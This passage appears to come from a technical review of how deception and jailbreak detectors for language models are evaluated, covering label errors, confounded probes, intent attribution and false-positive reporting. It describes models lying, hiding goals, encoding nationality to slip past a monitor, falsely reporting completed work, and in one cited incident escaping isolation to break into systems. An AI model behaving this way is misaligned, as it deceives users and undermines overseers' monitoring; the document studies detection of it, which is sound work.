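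detection rate = (700 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.01)/1,000 = 63.3%,

FPR = (990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.90)/1,000 = 1.89%.

The wrong labels make a good detector look mediocre. In general, let *e* be the share of positive labels that are wrong and *d* the share of negative labels that are wrong. A detector with a true detection rate *t* and a true false-positive rate *f* has measured rates of

*t*′ = (1 − *e*)*t* + *ef* and *f*′ = (1 − *d*)*f* + *dt*.

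Attacks mislabeled as harmless distort the measured FPR most when the detector's threshold is strict. If the detector's true FPR were 0.1%, the same ten attacks would raise the measured rate to 1.0%.

The formulas assume that the detector treats a mislabelled case like any other case of its true kind. If the detector responds to the same thing that determined the label, the errors make it look better than it is. Kumar's data for the 4B model are a good example. If his search was accurate, 40.8% of the "deceptive" responses gave the correct answer. A perfect detector of false answers could not tell these from honest responses, so it would rank only half of those pairs correctly, and its AUROC would be

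0.592 × 1 + 0.408 × 0.5 = 0.796.

A detector of the instruction would score 1 on these labels, and Kumar's probe scored almost as high, at 0.998. A developer who used these labels to choose between the instruction detector and a perfect detector of false answers would reject the detector of false answers.

### Labels that agree on every training example

It can be impossible to tell from the training data which of two properties a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so a probe trained only on these conversations could have learned either. The two are always opposite in conversations with rivals, so a probe whose AUROC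 there is *a* for the true bit must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals, which it then did every time. In those conversations, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the information was still there. An evaluator who saw only the first probe's score for the true bit might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from its own activations. The second probe had about twice as much training data and may simply have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, so its result leaves open whether the model believed or used the information.

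Testing on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the ambiguity. In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the other had an AUROC of 0.986.

Published lie detectors have similar problems. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the resulting 8,916 responses, the system prompt alone predicts whether the answer is true. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they placed both answers after the same character's prompt. In a third test, on other questions, the correct answer broke a formatting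 instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
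| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fall below chance once the system prompt no longer reveals the answer. The prompt is probably not the only cause, because when the model is told to play a flat-earther, a truthful answer is also unlikely and disobeys the instruction. The fourth probe hardly changes, as expected, since the prompt never predicts the label in its training data. But it fails almost completely on the formatting test, where it ranks answers by obedience instead of truth.

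Von Klinski and colleagues developed the last probe themselves. Its training data include cases where the model must answer falsely to obey, so, as they note, its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the test with characters is better evidence. They expect other confusions to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

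### Whether role play is deception

People can also dispute a label even when they agree on the facts. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its claims as lies if they contradict what it says as a helpful assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false content regardless of why the model wrote it. Smith and colleagues, who want to detect strategic deception, doubt that such role play qualifies. An actor, for example, says false things on stage without trying to make the audience believe them.

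Smith and colleagues' main example comes from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. The system prompt casts the model as a secret agent who guards classified material under the White House and is the only person to have noticed an incident. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the response also describes the agent snapping to attention and hiding his adrenaline, as a short story might. Smith and colleagues take this to suggest that the model read the prompt as a request for fiction. If so, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

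Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of the benchmark much less plausible than a set of prompts from real developers. When asked what job the writer of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious. The answers are therefore better evidence that models can recognise the scenarios as artificial than that they do so while playing the agent.

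The same doubt applies to the insider-trading tests, because the model plays a trading bot named Alpha with an elaborate background. If role play is not deception, the benchmark wrongly labels the secret agent as deceptive, so it counts a correct negative as a miss and a false alarm as a correct detection.

Obedience can look like deception even when the model isn't playing a character. In an early version of another dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. The dataset counts a wrong answer as deceptive if the model answers correctly without the threat. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying, since a model trying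 to fool the user would be unlikely to admit it, though Gemma may also have tried to deceive and failed to suppress the explanation.

### Whether a prompt changes what the model believes

Many tests establish what a model believes in one conversation and count a contradiction in another as a lie. This works only if the belief stays the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and Gemini then said it was Qwen. Gemini may have believed this rather than lied, because they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

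The paper concludes that the prompt "You are Qwen" probably changed Gemini's belief, so that its answer "I am Qwen" was honest. Gemini may instead have only been following its system prompt very closely. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. An obedient model could take "pretend" as permission to stop when asked, and find no such permission in "You are Qwen".

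Training can create the same uncertainty. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. In one case, a probe did not identify the denials as lies. The researchers argue that it was still working correctly, because the model may not have believed it had the goal in that conversation. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.93.

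That explanation may be right, and the researchers checked it with another method that interprets activations. But the test is weak without an independent way to establish what the model believes. If researchers can explain a miss by saying that the model believed its answer, almost no result would count against the probe.

### Four sources of labels

Labels taken from instructions are easy to produce and leave no doubt about what the model was told. They don't record how it responded, and in Natarajan and colleagues' instruction pairs, the response was the same under both instructions.

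Asking the model separately what it believes brings the label closer to the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under the ordinary assistant prompt and discarded those where the answers did not match the facts. This removes many cases where the model did not know the answer, but it assumes that the model holds the same belief under the new prompt. Asking in the same conversation as the suspected lie avoids that assumption, but a model that is keeping up a lie may lie again.

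A judge model can read thousands of responses and catch the failed lies that labels based on instructions get wrong. However, its verdict depends on the definition in its prompt and the other information it is given, as the HarmBench example shows. Depending on the definition, it could call the secret agent's answer dishonest or fictional. The judge also works from the text, so it may be unable to distinguish a lie from a false statement that the tested model believes.

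Human reviewers can notice stage directions or a useless recipe, but they are slow and expensive, so human-labelled sets tend to be small. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), the set used to validate HarmBench's classifier has 596 pairs of requests and answers, each labelled by a majority vote of three annotators. If each annotator were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Voting does not help when all three misunderstand the definition in the same way, and human reviewers can't observe a model's beliefs either.

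Combining sources of labels removes some errors. Von Klinski and colleagues used belief questions, a judge model and a manual check by one author, and kept only questions on which all three language models gave the required answers. This makes the labels more trustworthy but also removes ambiguous cases, so detectors may score better on this dataset than they would on ordinary conversations.

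## What a detection can show about intent

An AI agent might report that it has deleted a batch of emails that are still in the inbox, and a deception probe might flag the report. Anyone can check the inbox and see that the report is false, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent meant to mislead the user. The flag helps determine this only if the probe responds to intent.

### From a flag to a claim about intent

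The inference from a flag to "this model intended to deceive" rests on four premises:

| Premise | Evidence it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector separates the labelled cases | Good scores on new examples with the same kind of label | Plentiful |
| The labels mark intent | Independent signs that the model acted in order to create a false belief | Rare, since most labels record an instruction or a contradiction |
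| The detector responds to intent, not to something that accompanies it | Tests in which intent and its usual companions come apart | Patchy, and many probes fail such tests |
| The same relation holds in the new case | Tests on verified deception of a similar kind | Almost none for strategic deception that nobody asked for |

A high AUROC supports only the claim that the detector separates the labelled cases. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers. Ten are strategic lies, 190 are falsehoods it states because a user asked it to play a liar, and the rest are honest. A detector flags 90% of each kind of falsehood and 1% of the honest answers, which makes 9 + 171 + 98 = 278 flags. About 65% of the flagged answers are false, compared with 2% of all answers, so a flag is strong evidence of a falsehood. But strategic lies make up 5% of the flagged falsehoods and 5% of all falsehoods, so a flag is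 no evidence that a falsehood was strategic.

This follows from Bayes' rule. A flag multiplies the odds between two explanations by

P(flag | intent to deceive)/P(flag | other explanation),

which here is 0.9/0.9 = 1. A test of an intent detector therefore has to include the closest look-alikes of intended deception, not only honest answers.

### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a framework from animal research to describe behavior that can be mistaken for intentional deception. In passive deception, an animal misleads others without doing anything. For example, a stick insect's body fools predators, and the insect has no control over this.

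Conditioned deception depends on the situation, but an instinct or a learned habit is enough to explain it. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. Its owner falsely believed it needed the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues classify a language model the same way if it was trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

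In tactical deception, also called complex deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs, not just out of habit. A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will overestimate the hand and fold, and would play differently if the opponent had seen the cards. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1983 argument by Wimmer and colleagues that deceiving someone requires conceiving of that person's false belief as a step in one's own plan. Strategic deception, the kind that worries developers most, falls into this category.

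It can be hard to tell which level a model's behaviour belongs to. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications, and a second copy used the summaries to decide who got a loan. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor.

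The model may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some nationalities, without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question. Until then, nobody can say whether an intent detector that does not flag this model is correct or has missed a case.

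### A counterfactual test

Conditioned and tactical deception can look identical in a single transcript. They differ in whether the behaviour would have changed if the audience had known more. If a dog keeps whining in front of an obviously sceptical owner, that suggests the whining is a conditioned habit. The equivalent test for an AI system is to change what the system believes its audience knows, keep everything else the same, and check whether its behaviour changes.

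Take the agent that falsely reported deleting emails. An evaluator could rerun the task many times, adding one sentence about the user before the agent writes its report. Three explanations of the false report make different predictions:

| What the agent learns about the user | Tactical deception | Habit of reporting success | Learned rule: admit failure if the user has the log |
|---|---|---|---|
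| Has not received the activity log | False report | False report | False report |
| Has received the log and read it | Honest report | False report | Honest report |
| Has received the log, but the file won't open | False report | False report | Honest report |
| Saw the deletion fail on a shared screen | Honest report | False report | False report |

An evaluator who compared only the first two situations could not tell tactical deception from the learned rule. The other two situations distinguish the two explanations because having the log and knowing what happened no longer occur together. A more complicated rule could still fit all four situations, but each new way of conveying the same knowledge makes that less likely.

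As one control, the evaluator should ask a separate copy of the agent what the user knows, because an agent that misread the sentence might keep lying for that reason alone. As another, the evaluator should include runs in which the deletion succeeds, to check whether the sentences affect reports in general. The test also needs many runs. If the agent lies in 40% of 200 runs with an uninformed user and 20% of 200 runs with an informed one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 29.

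In the central comparison of *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played Alpha, the bot from the insider-trading tests, and had to say whether it had received an inside tip. Its manager, Amy, either knew nothing about the origin of the trade or had already seen the tip. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it answered. With an uninformed Amy, Gemma favoured concealment by 33 percentage points more than with an Amy who had seen the tip, and Qwen by 13 points more.

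This is evidence that what the audience knows affects the answer, which a fixed habit of denial would not explain. However, the averages combine results that varied greatly with the wording of the question. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. If the model chose its answers for their effect on Amy, the wording should not matter so much. A follow-up experiment on the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

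Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. This raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealing the tip preserved the gains, and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's concealment rose by 9 and 4 points respectively. A trader who cared about returns would have concealed less when concealment forfeited the gains. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs, so it is only weak evidence that the stated goal was not what caused the concealment.

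A separate experiment shows why one false answer is poor evidence of intent. Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so they sometimes give a less likely answer. Shkolnikov showed the models a log and asked a factual question about it. When the sampling rule left the false answer possible, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, even though the models generally gave the true one a higher probability. A transcript does not show whether a false answer was a lie or a result of this random sampling.

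Shkolnikov also asks where the deceptive strategy came from. Telling the model to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a goal and a motive. This matters more for predicting whether a model would deceive without such help than for judging intent, because a press officer who lies on orders still means to mislead the public. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the model.

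### Why beliefs and goals are hard to attribute

Even a well-designed counterfactual test relies on assumptions about what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical view of such states, on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so anyone who knows two of them can make a reasonable guess about the third.

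An animal's desires are fairly safe to assume, so a hungry dog that walks to an empty bowl probably believes there is food in it. With a language model, both beliefs and desires are uncertain. When Alpha denies receiving the tip, the model may believe the trade is real and want to keep the gains, or it may believe it is writing a story and want to write a good one. Either combination would lead to the same denial. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a language model "wants" to reduce its training error to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which describes what shaped the animal's behaviour, not what it thinks about.

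A model's beliefs also change with its prompt, as when Gemini believed it was Qwen. An evaluator who changes the scenario to test a belief may therefore change the belief itself, or lead the model to role-play.

People's actions often reveal what they believe. Someone who says there is no money in the house and then moves it somewhere safer has shown that they were lying. A chatbot only produces text, so when two of its statements conflict, there is no separate action to show which one it believes. Agents that use tools are easier to study because researchers can compare their actions with their statements.

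Asking a model afterwards what it intended is also unreliable. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only "DONE". The transcript at that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time. Yet when asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten options, so they can't have been reporting a choice made earlier in the run. When the prompt did specify a secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 test cases. A model that later says it meant to deceive may likewise be producing an explanation on the spot.

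### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues examine five ways to avoid these difficulties. They consider several of them valuable but none sufficient.

One approach is to detect statements a model knows are false, without trying to determine its intent. This requires no theory of the model's motives, and such statements are much easier to elicit than strategic lies. *Telling FIBS* takes this approach, using a training set of 163,016 transcripts. It counts a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence that it does, if the model says it once pressure to say otherwise is removed, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

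The approach can detect lies that are invisible in the text. In one test, two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. The probe might have used another difference between the two models, but a second test used a single model that had a hidden goal only when talking to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to other users.

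That is good evidence that the probe tracks more than the wording of a denial. It doesn't show the model's motive, which the researchers intentionally left open, or whether lines in a role play count as false. To catch models that mislead with true statements, Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and running the falsehood detector on the answers, so that a model would have to lie outright to keep up the deception.

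Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes out a plan to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt. But this method labels a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, so a test that uses these labels can't show whether a detector would catch such deceptions. Smith and colleagues consider these labels sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complex plans without writing them down. *Telling FIBS* warns that models are becoming more capable without written reasoning and that developers have accidentally put pressure on that reasoning during training.

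Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and lie about it, and can make it hide that belief more persistently than an ordinary model would. However, fine-tuning shapes what a model says and may not change what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.

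They then built 13 models for which there is better evidence of belief. One has the hidden belief that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is evidence of the belief, just as people's actions can reveal beliefs they deny.

On the 13 models, two existing detectors performed at or near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases left unflagged. A new probe reached 0.65, and a judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82. On instructed lies by the original models, the probes and the other non-judge detector had medians of 0.81 to 0.85. The judge had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the chain of thought to verify the models' beliefs. They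 point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes something it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases whose lies are detectable in some way.

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on seven of these models and one new one, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The low scores therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on probes. But the test kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so it too provides little evidence about lies a model never spells out. A simple baseline also did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. It used the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had answered truthfully.

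A fourth option is to study cases from real use, where agents' actions can contradict their words. A detector that works on such cases is also useful in itself, whatever the model intended. But real cases have more possible explanations than designed ones. For example, a model that makes its work look convincing to an automated grader may have learned a reflex that earned rewards. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

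Incidents in 2026 made it harder to doubt that AI agents can mislead people on purpose, but they didn't settle the question. *Telling FIBS* describes agents that tried to mislead people while seemingly aware that their overseers would object. Shkolnikov discusses one of the incidents, in which models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. He considers it strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of deceptive agency, because the task supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the models working on it. That is a fair point about where the goal came from, but it leaves open whether the agents misled anyone on purpose while pursuing it. Finding out would require rerunning the test with different audiences.

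The last option is to train detectors on simple deception and hope they also work on strategic deception. This sort of generalisation has often succeeded in machine learning. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether it works here, though they do not claim it will fail. They add that a developer would want evidence before pausing a deployment because of a detector. They suggest testing detectors in games where lying helps players win. If two equally good players compete and only one has a detector, that player should win more than half the time if the detector works, and nobody has to label any lies. Even then, the detector might only recognise which role a player has, because in games such as Werewolf the role largely determines who needs to lie.

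### Whether probes capture intent

Natarajan and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that their probes detect deceptive intent, because the training prompts explained far more of the variance in the probes' performance than the facts did. They reason that changing the prompt changes the kind of intent, while changing the facts changes only the content, so a probe that depends on the prompt and hardly at all on the facts must have learned intent.

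The result counts against the idea that the probes mainly detect a topic. The probes also work on some conversations that don't contain the training prompts, so they are not just matching the words in those prompts. The generic probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset in which models were explicitly prompted to lie.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the design of the training data would produce the same pattern even if the probe didn't detect intent. Each fact appears after both prompts, so the probe can't use the facts to separate the two groups and has to rely on differences that come from the prompt. It could be detecting an intention that the prompt creates, a trace of the instruction itself, or the character the prompt describes.

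The choice of tokens makes the problem clearer. One of the five options used only the formatting tokens of the chat, not the words of the answer. If a factor has *k* equally common options and one of them differs from the average of the others by *d*, the variance it explains is at least

*d*² × (*k* − 1)/*k*².

The choice of which tokens to probe explained 0.6% of the variance in probe performance. Assuming the experiment was balanced across the five choices, the average gap between probes that read none of the answer and the other probes was at most √(0.006/0.16), or about 0.19 standard deviations. Probes that read none of the answer therefore did nearly as well as the others on average, which suggests the useful information was already present before the model began to answer. That information could reflect an intention or just a record of the instruction.

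Cases where a model resists an instruction to lie can help distinguish the two explanations, because only a probe that detects the instruction should give the honest answer a high score. In an example from the paper, a system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the crashes of its 737 MAX. The model answers truthfully, but the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

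The example comes from the part of the MASK benchmark on which the generic probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In every case in that part, the model faces pressure to lie, but it sometimes tells the truth anyway. A probe that detects instructions to lie should do well when the model has been told to lie only in the cases where it lies, and badly when it is under similar pressure in every case. Kumar's finding that failed lies score as high as successful ones also fits this explanation. Specialised probes did better on these questions, so some of them may respond to more than the instruction, but the variance experiment can't show that they are responding to intent.

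### Correlation and causes inside the model

A probe's accuracy shows that some pattern in the activations correlates with the label, but not that the pattern helps produce the behaviour. Smith and colleagues note that a useful feature could be a cause of deception or a by-product of it. For example, a model might have a feature that responds to false statements no matter who wrote them.

To look for a cause, a researcher changes the activations and observes what the model does. If **h** is the list of activations and **v** the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

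**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**

removes the direction, and **h**′ = **h** + *λ***v** strengthens it by an amount *λ*. If the model lies less without the direction and more with it, and random directions have no such effect, the direction plays some part in lying.

If removing the direction changes nothing, other directions may carry the same information, as happened when Fomin deleted his shortcut features. If the model becomes less truthful, the direction may control only accuracy. Shkolnikov argues that being able to steer a model towards or away from the truth doesn't show that the model prefers a falsehood because it misleads someone. A more informative experiment would combine the intervention with the counterfactual test. If strengthening the direction produced more false reports to users who don't know what happened, but not to users who do, the result would be much harder to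 explain as a loss of accuracy.

A detector can be useful even if the signal it detects doesn't cause deception. Interrogators look for stress, which often accompanies lying in people but isn't necessary for it. A by-product of deceptive intent would be good evidence of intent if it reliably appeared when the intent was present and rarely otherwise. Evidence that a signal helps cause deception mainly gives some reason to expect the signal in new cases, because a model that needs a certain mechanism to deceive can't easily deceive without it.

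A model's deceptions may also share no common mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves away to reveal an attack by another. The program may have no internal feature for this tactic, because each such move comes from a separate search. If a model's deceptions arose similarly, a probe that detected one might miss another.

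### The user's intent

A flagged prompt does not show that the user is malicious, even when the detector is right. Researchers send jailbreaks to test a model, and curious people copy them from websites. In a prompt injection, the user may be the victim. Every prompt in a jailbreak benchmark came from someone running a test, so a detector could flag all of them correctly and the results would still not show whether a user is malicious. An operator who wants to suspend an account needs other evidence, such as what the user did with the answers or how they responded to a refusal.

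### Uses that need no claim about intent

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach for current methods. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector helps auditors find problems, even if it responds only to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour.

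Operators and developers can make many practical decisions from a detector's flag without a view about why the model did what it did. An operator can use a flag to start a review, hold a payment until someone has checked it, save the full record of a session, or pass the case to a slower detector. Developers can use flags to choose which transcripts to read first. These uses still require a tolerable number of false alarms.

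In the email case, a reviewer can first establish what the agent did, tell the user that the emails are still there, and delete them. The motive matters when the developer decides how to prevent a repeat. If the agent has a habit of reporting success, more training on honest failure reports may be enough, and ordinary tests can show whether the training worked. An agent that lies only when it expects to get away with it might pass those tests and continue to lie elsewhere. The developer can't determine from a flag which kind of agent this is, but can use the flag to find transcripts worth rerunning with a better-informed user.

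## How to report false-positive rates

A false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.4% could mean that a detector flagged 2 of 500 chatbot messages or 400 of 100,000 trivia questions. From the percentage alone, a reader can't predict how many false alarms the detector will raise in another product. Seven more pieces of information make a prediction possible, or at least show how uncertain it is:

| Item | What it lets the reader work out |
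|---|---|
| The harmless population, and how the testers knew it was harmless | Whether the test cases resemble the reader's own |
| The unit counted (message, answer, conversation or user) | How often one user will meet a false alarm |
| The threshold and the data that set it | Whether the same cases set the threshold and measured the FPR, in which case the FPR matches its target automatically |
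| The target FPR and the realised FPR | How far the threshold drifted on new cases |
| The number of harmless cases, with an interval | How much of the result could be chance |
| The detection rate for each attack family at that threshold | What the operator gets in return for the false alarms |
| Expected true and false flags at stated base rates | The workload, and the share of flags that are right |

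Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the data used to set the threshold, the actual FPR on realistic traffic, and the detection rate for each family at stated FPRs. For detectors that use a reference bank, they also recommend reporting results from several different banks. The rate's unit and the number of cases matter just as much, because either can change what the rate means by a factor of ten or more.

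### Intervals for small counts

Suppose a detector flags none of *n* harmless cases. Its true FPR, *f*, could still be above zero, because a detector with that rate has a chance of (1 − *f*)ⁿ of producing no flags. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Finding no false positives in 300 benign prompts is compatible with an FPR of up to 1%, and showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives. In the earlier example with 100 attacks per million prompts, the FPR would have to be about 1 in 24,000 for half the flags to be correct. Showing this would take about 72,000 such prompts.

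A test that allows no false positives is hard on good detectors. The last column of this table gives the chance that a detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass:

| False positives allowed | Cases needed to show an FPR below 0.1% | Chance that a detector with an FPR of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
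| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test. Adding cases until the count happens to pass would weaken the guarantee.

When a detector flags some harmless cases, the reader needs both ends of the confidence interval for its false-positive rate (FPR). The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-3 flagged 2 of 500 real messages at its strict setting, or 0.4%. The exact 95% interval is about 0.05% to 1.4%. If the true FPR were at the low end, two or more flags would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the high end, two or fewer would be equally rare. In the million-prompt example, the probe would raise about 500 false flags at the low end, with a precision of 8%, and about 14,000 at the high end, with a precision of 0.3%.

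The interval also includes 1%, the rate the threshold was meant to produce. A detector with a true FPR of 1% would flag two or fewer of 500 prompts about 12% of the time, so the lower observed rate is only weak evidence that the probe did better than its target.

Tehabsim and colleagues estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases. It works badly for rare events. If the detector flagged nothing, no new sample can contain a flag, and the interval is zero to zero. For two flags in 500, the bootstrap interval is roughly 0% to 1.0%, and its upper end is too low.

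The choice of threshold adds further uncertainty. When a tester sets the threshold for an FPR of 1% on 1,000 prompts, only about ten scores lie above it, and the true FPR on prompts of the same kind could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The tester therefore has to measure the realised rate on prompts that weren't used to set the threshold.

All these calculations assume the cases are independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 300 users, and the detector flags either all of a user's prompts or none of them, the test has only 300 independent cases. If there are no false positives, the upper limit on the FPR is then 1%, not 0.1%. An interval also doesn't account for a change of population, such as the one from curated instructions to real messages, which multiplied several detectors' FPRs.

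### Turns and conversations

If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless *n*-turn conversations with at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A false-positive rate of 2% per turn becomes about 45% per 30-turn conversation. An operator who suspends a conversation after any flag would interrupt nearly half of all harmless conversations of that length.

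Errors are rarely independent, because some conversations are harder for the detector than others. If the FPR is 2% per turn, the rate per conversation could be as low as 2%, if the detector flags every turn of a few conversations, or as high as 60%, if no conversation has more than one false flag. Suppose that the FPR per turn is 0.5% for 90% of conversations and 15.5% for the other 10%, perhaps those of nurses and security engineers. The average is still 2% per turn, but only about 23% of all conversations contain a false flag, compared with 99% of those in the smaller group. The tester therefore has to run the detector on whole harmless conversations and count how many it flags.

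Reporting a per-turn FPR next to a per-conversation detection rate can make a useless detector look good. Imagine a detector that flags 2% of turns at random. It flags 45% of 30-turn conversations, harmless or not, so a flag doesn't change the odds of an attack. But its developer could truthfully report a detection rate of 45% and an FPR of 2%, and a reader would think that a flag multiplies those odds by 23.

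The *AgentDecept* results described earlier have this mismatch. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested took 16 turns on average, so if errors are independent, an FPR of 1% per turn becomes 15% per transcript. With the FPR set at 1% per turn, the probe for false claims detected 18.9% of deceptive transcripts, so it might flag them only slightly more often than honest ones. Correlated errors would lower the 15% figure, but the published rates don't show by how much.

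The unit can also be smaller than a turn. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a probe that scores a model's answer token by token and stops the answer at the first flag. If errors were independent, an FPR of 0.001% per token would stop about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not cause a flag.

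An FPR should be calculated only over cases that received a verdict, and the remaining cases should be reported separately. Zhang and colleagues report their deception rates this way, with uncertain verdicts and judge errors listed separately. If a judge gives readable verdicts on 900 of 1,000 harmless cases and flags 9 of them, its FPR is 1% over those 900. But if the operator also blocks the 100 cases that the judge couldn't classify, 10.9% of the harmless cases get blocked.

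### Ordinary and difficult harmless cases

Some harmless prompts look much more like attacks than others. Biswas took the harmless prompts with words typical of attacks from NotInject, a dataset with 339 of them. The thresholds were the ones set for a 1% FPR on 399 more ordinary prompts. The last two columns of this table are calculations for a product where 5% of harmless prompts resemble NotInject and the rest resemble the ordinary ones:

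| Detector | FPR on NotInject | 95% interval | FPR in the product | Share of false alarms from difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 46.0% | 41–51% | 3.3% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 19.2% | 15–24% | 1.9% | 50% |
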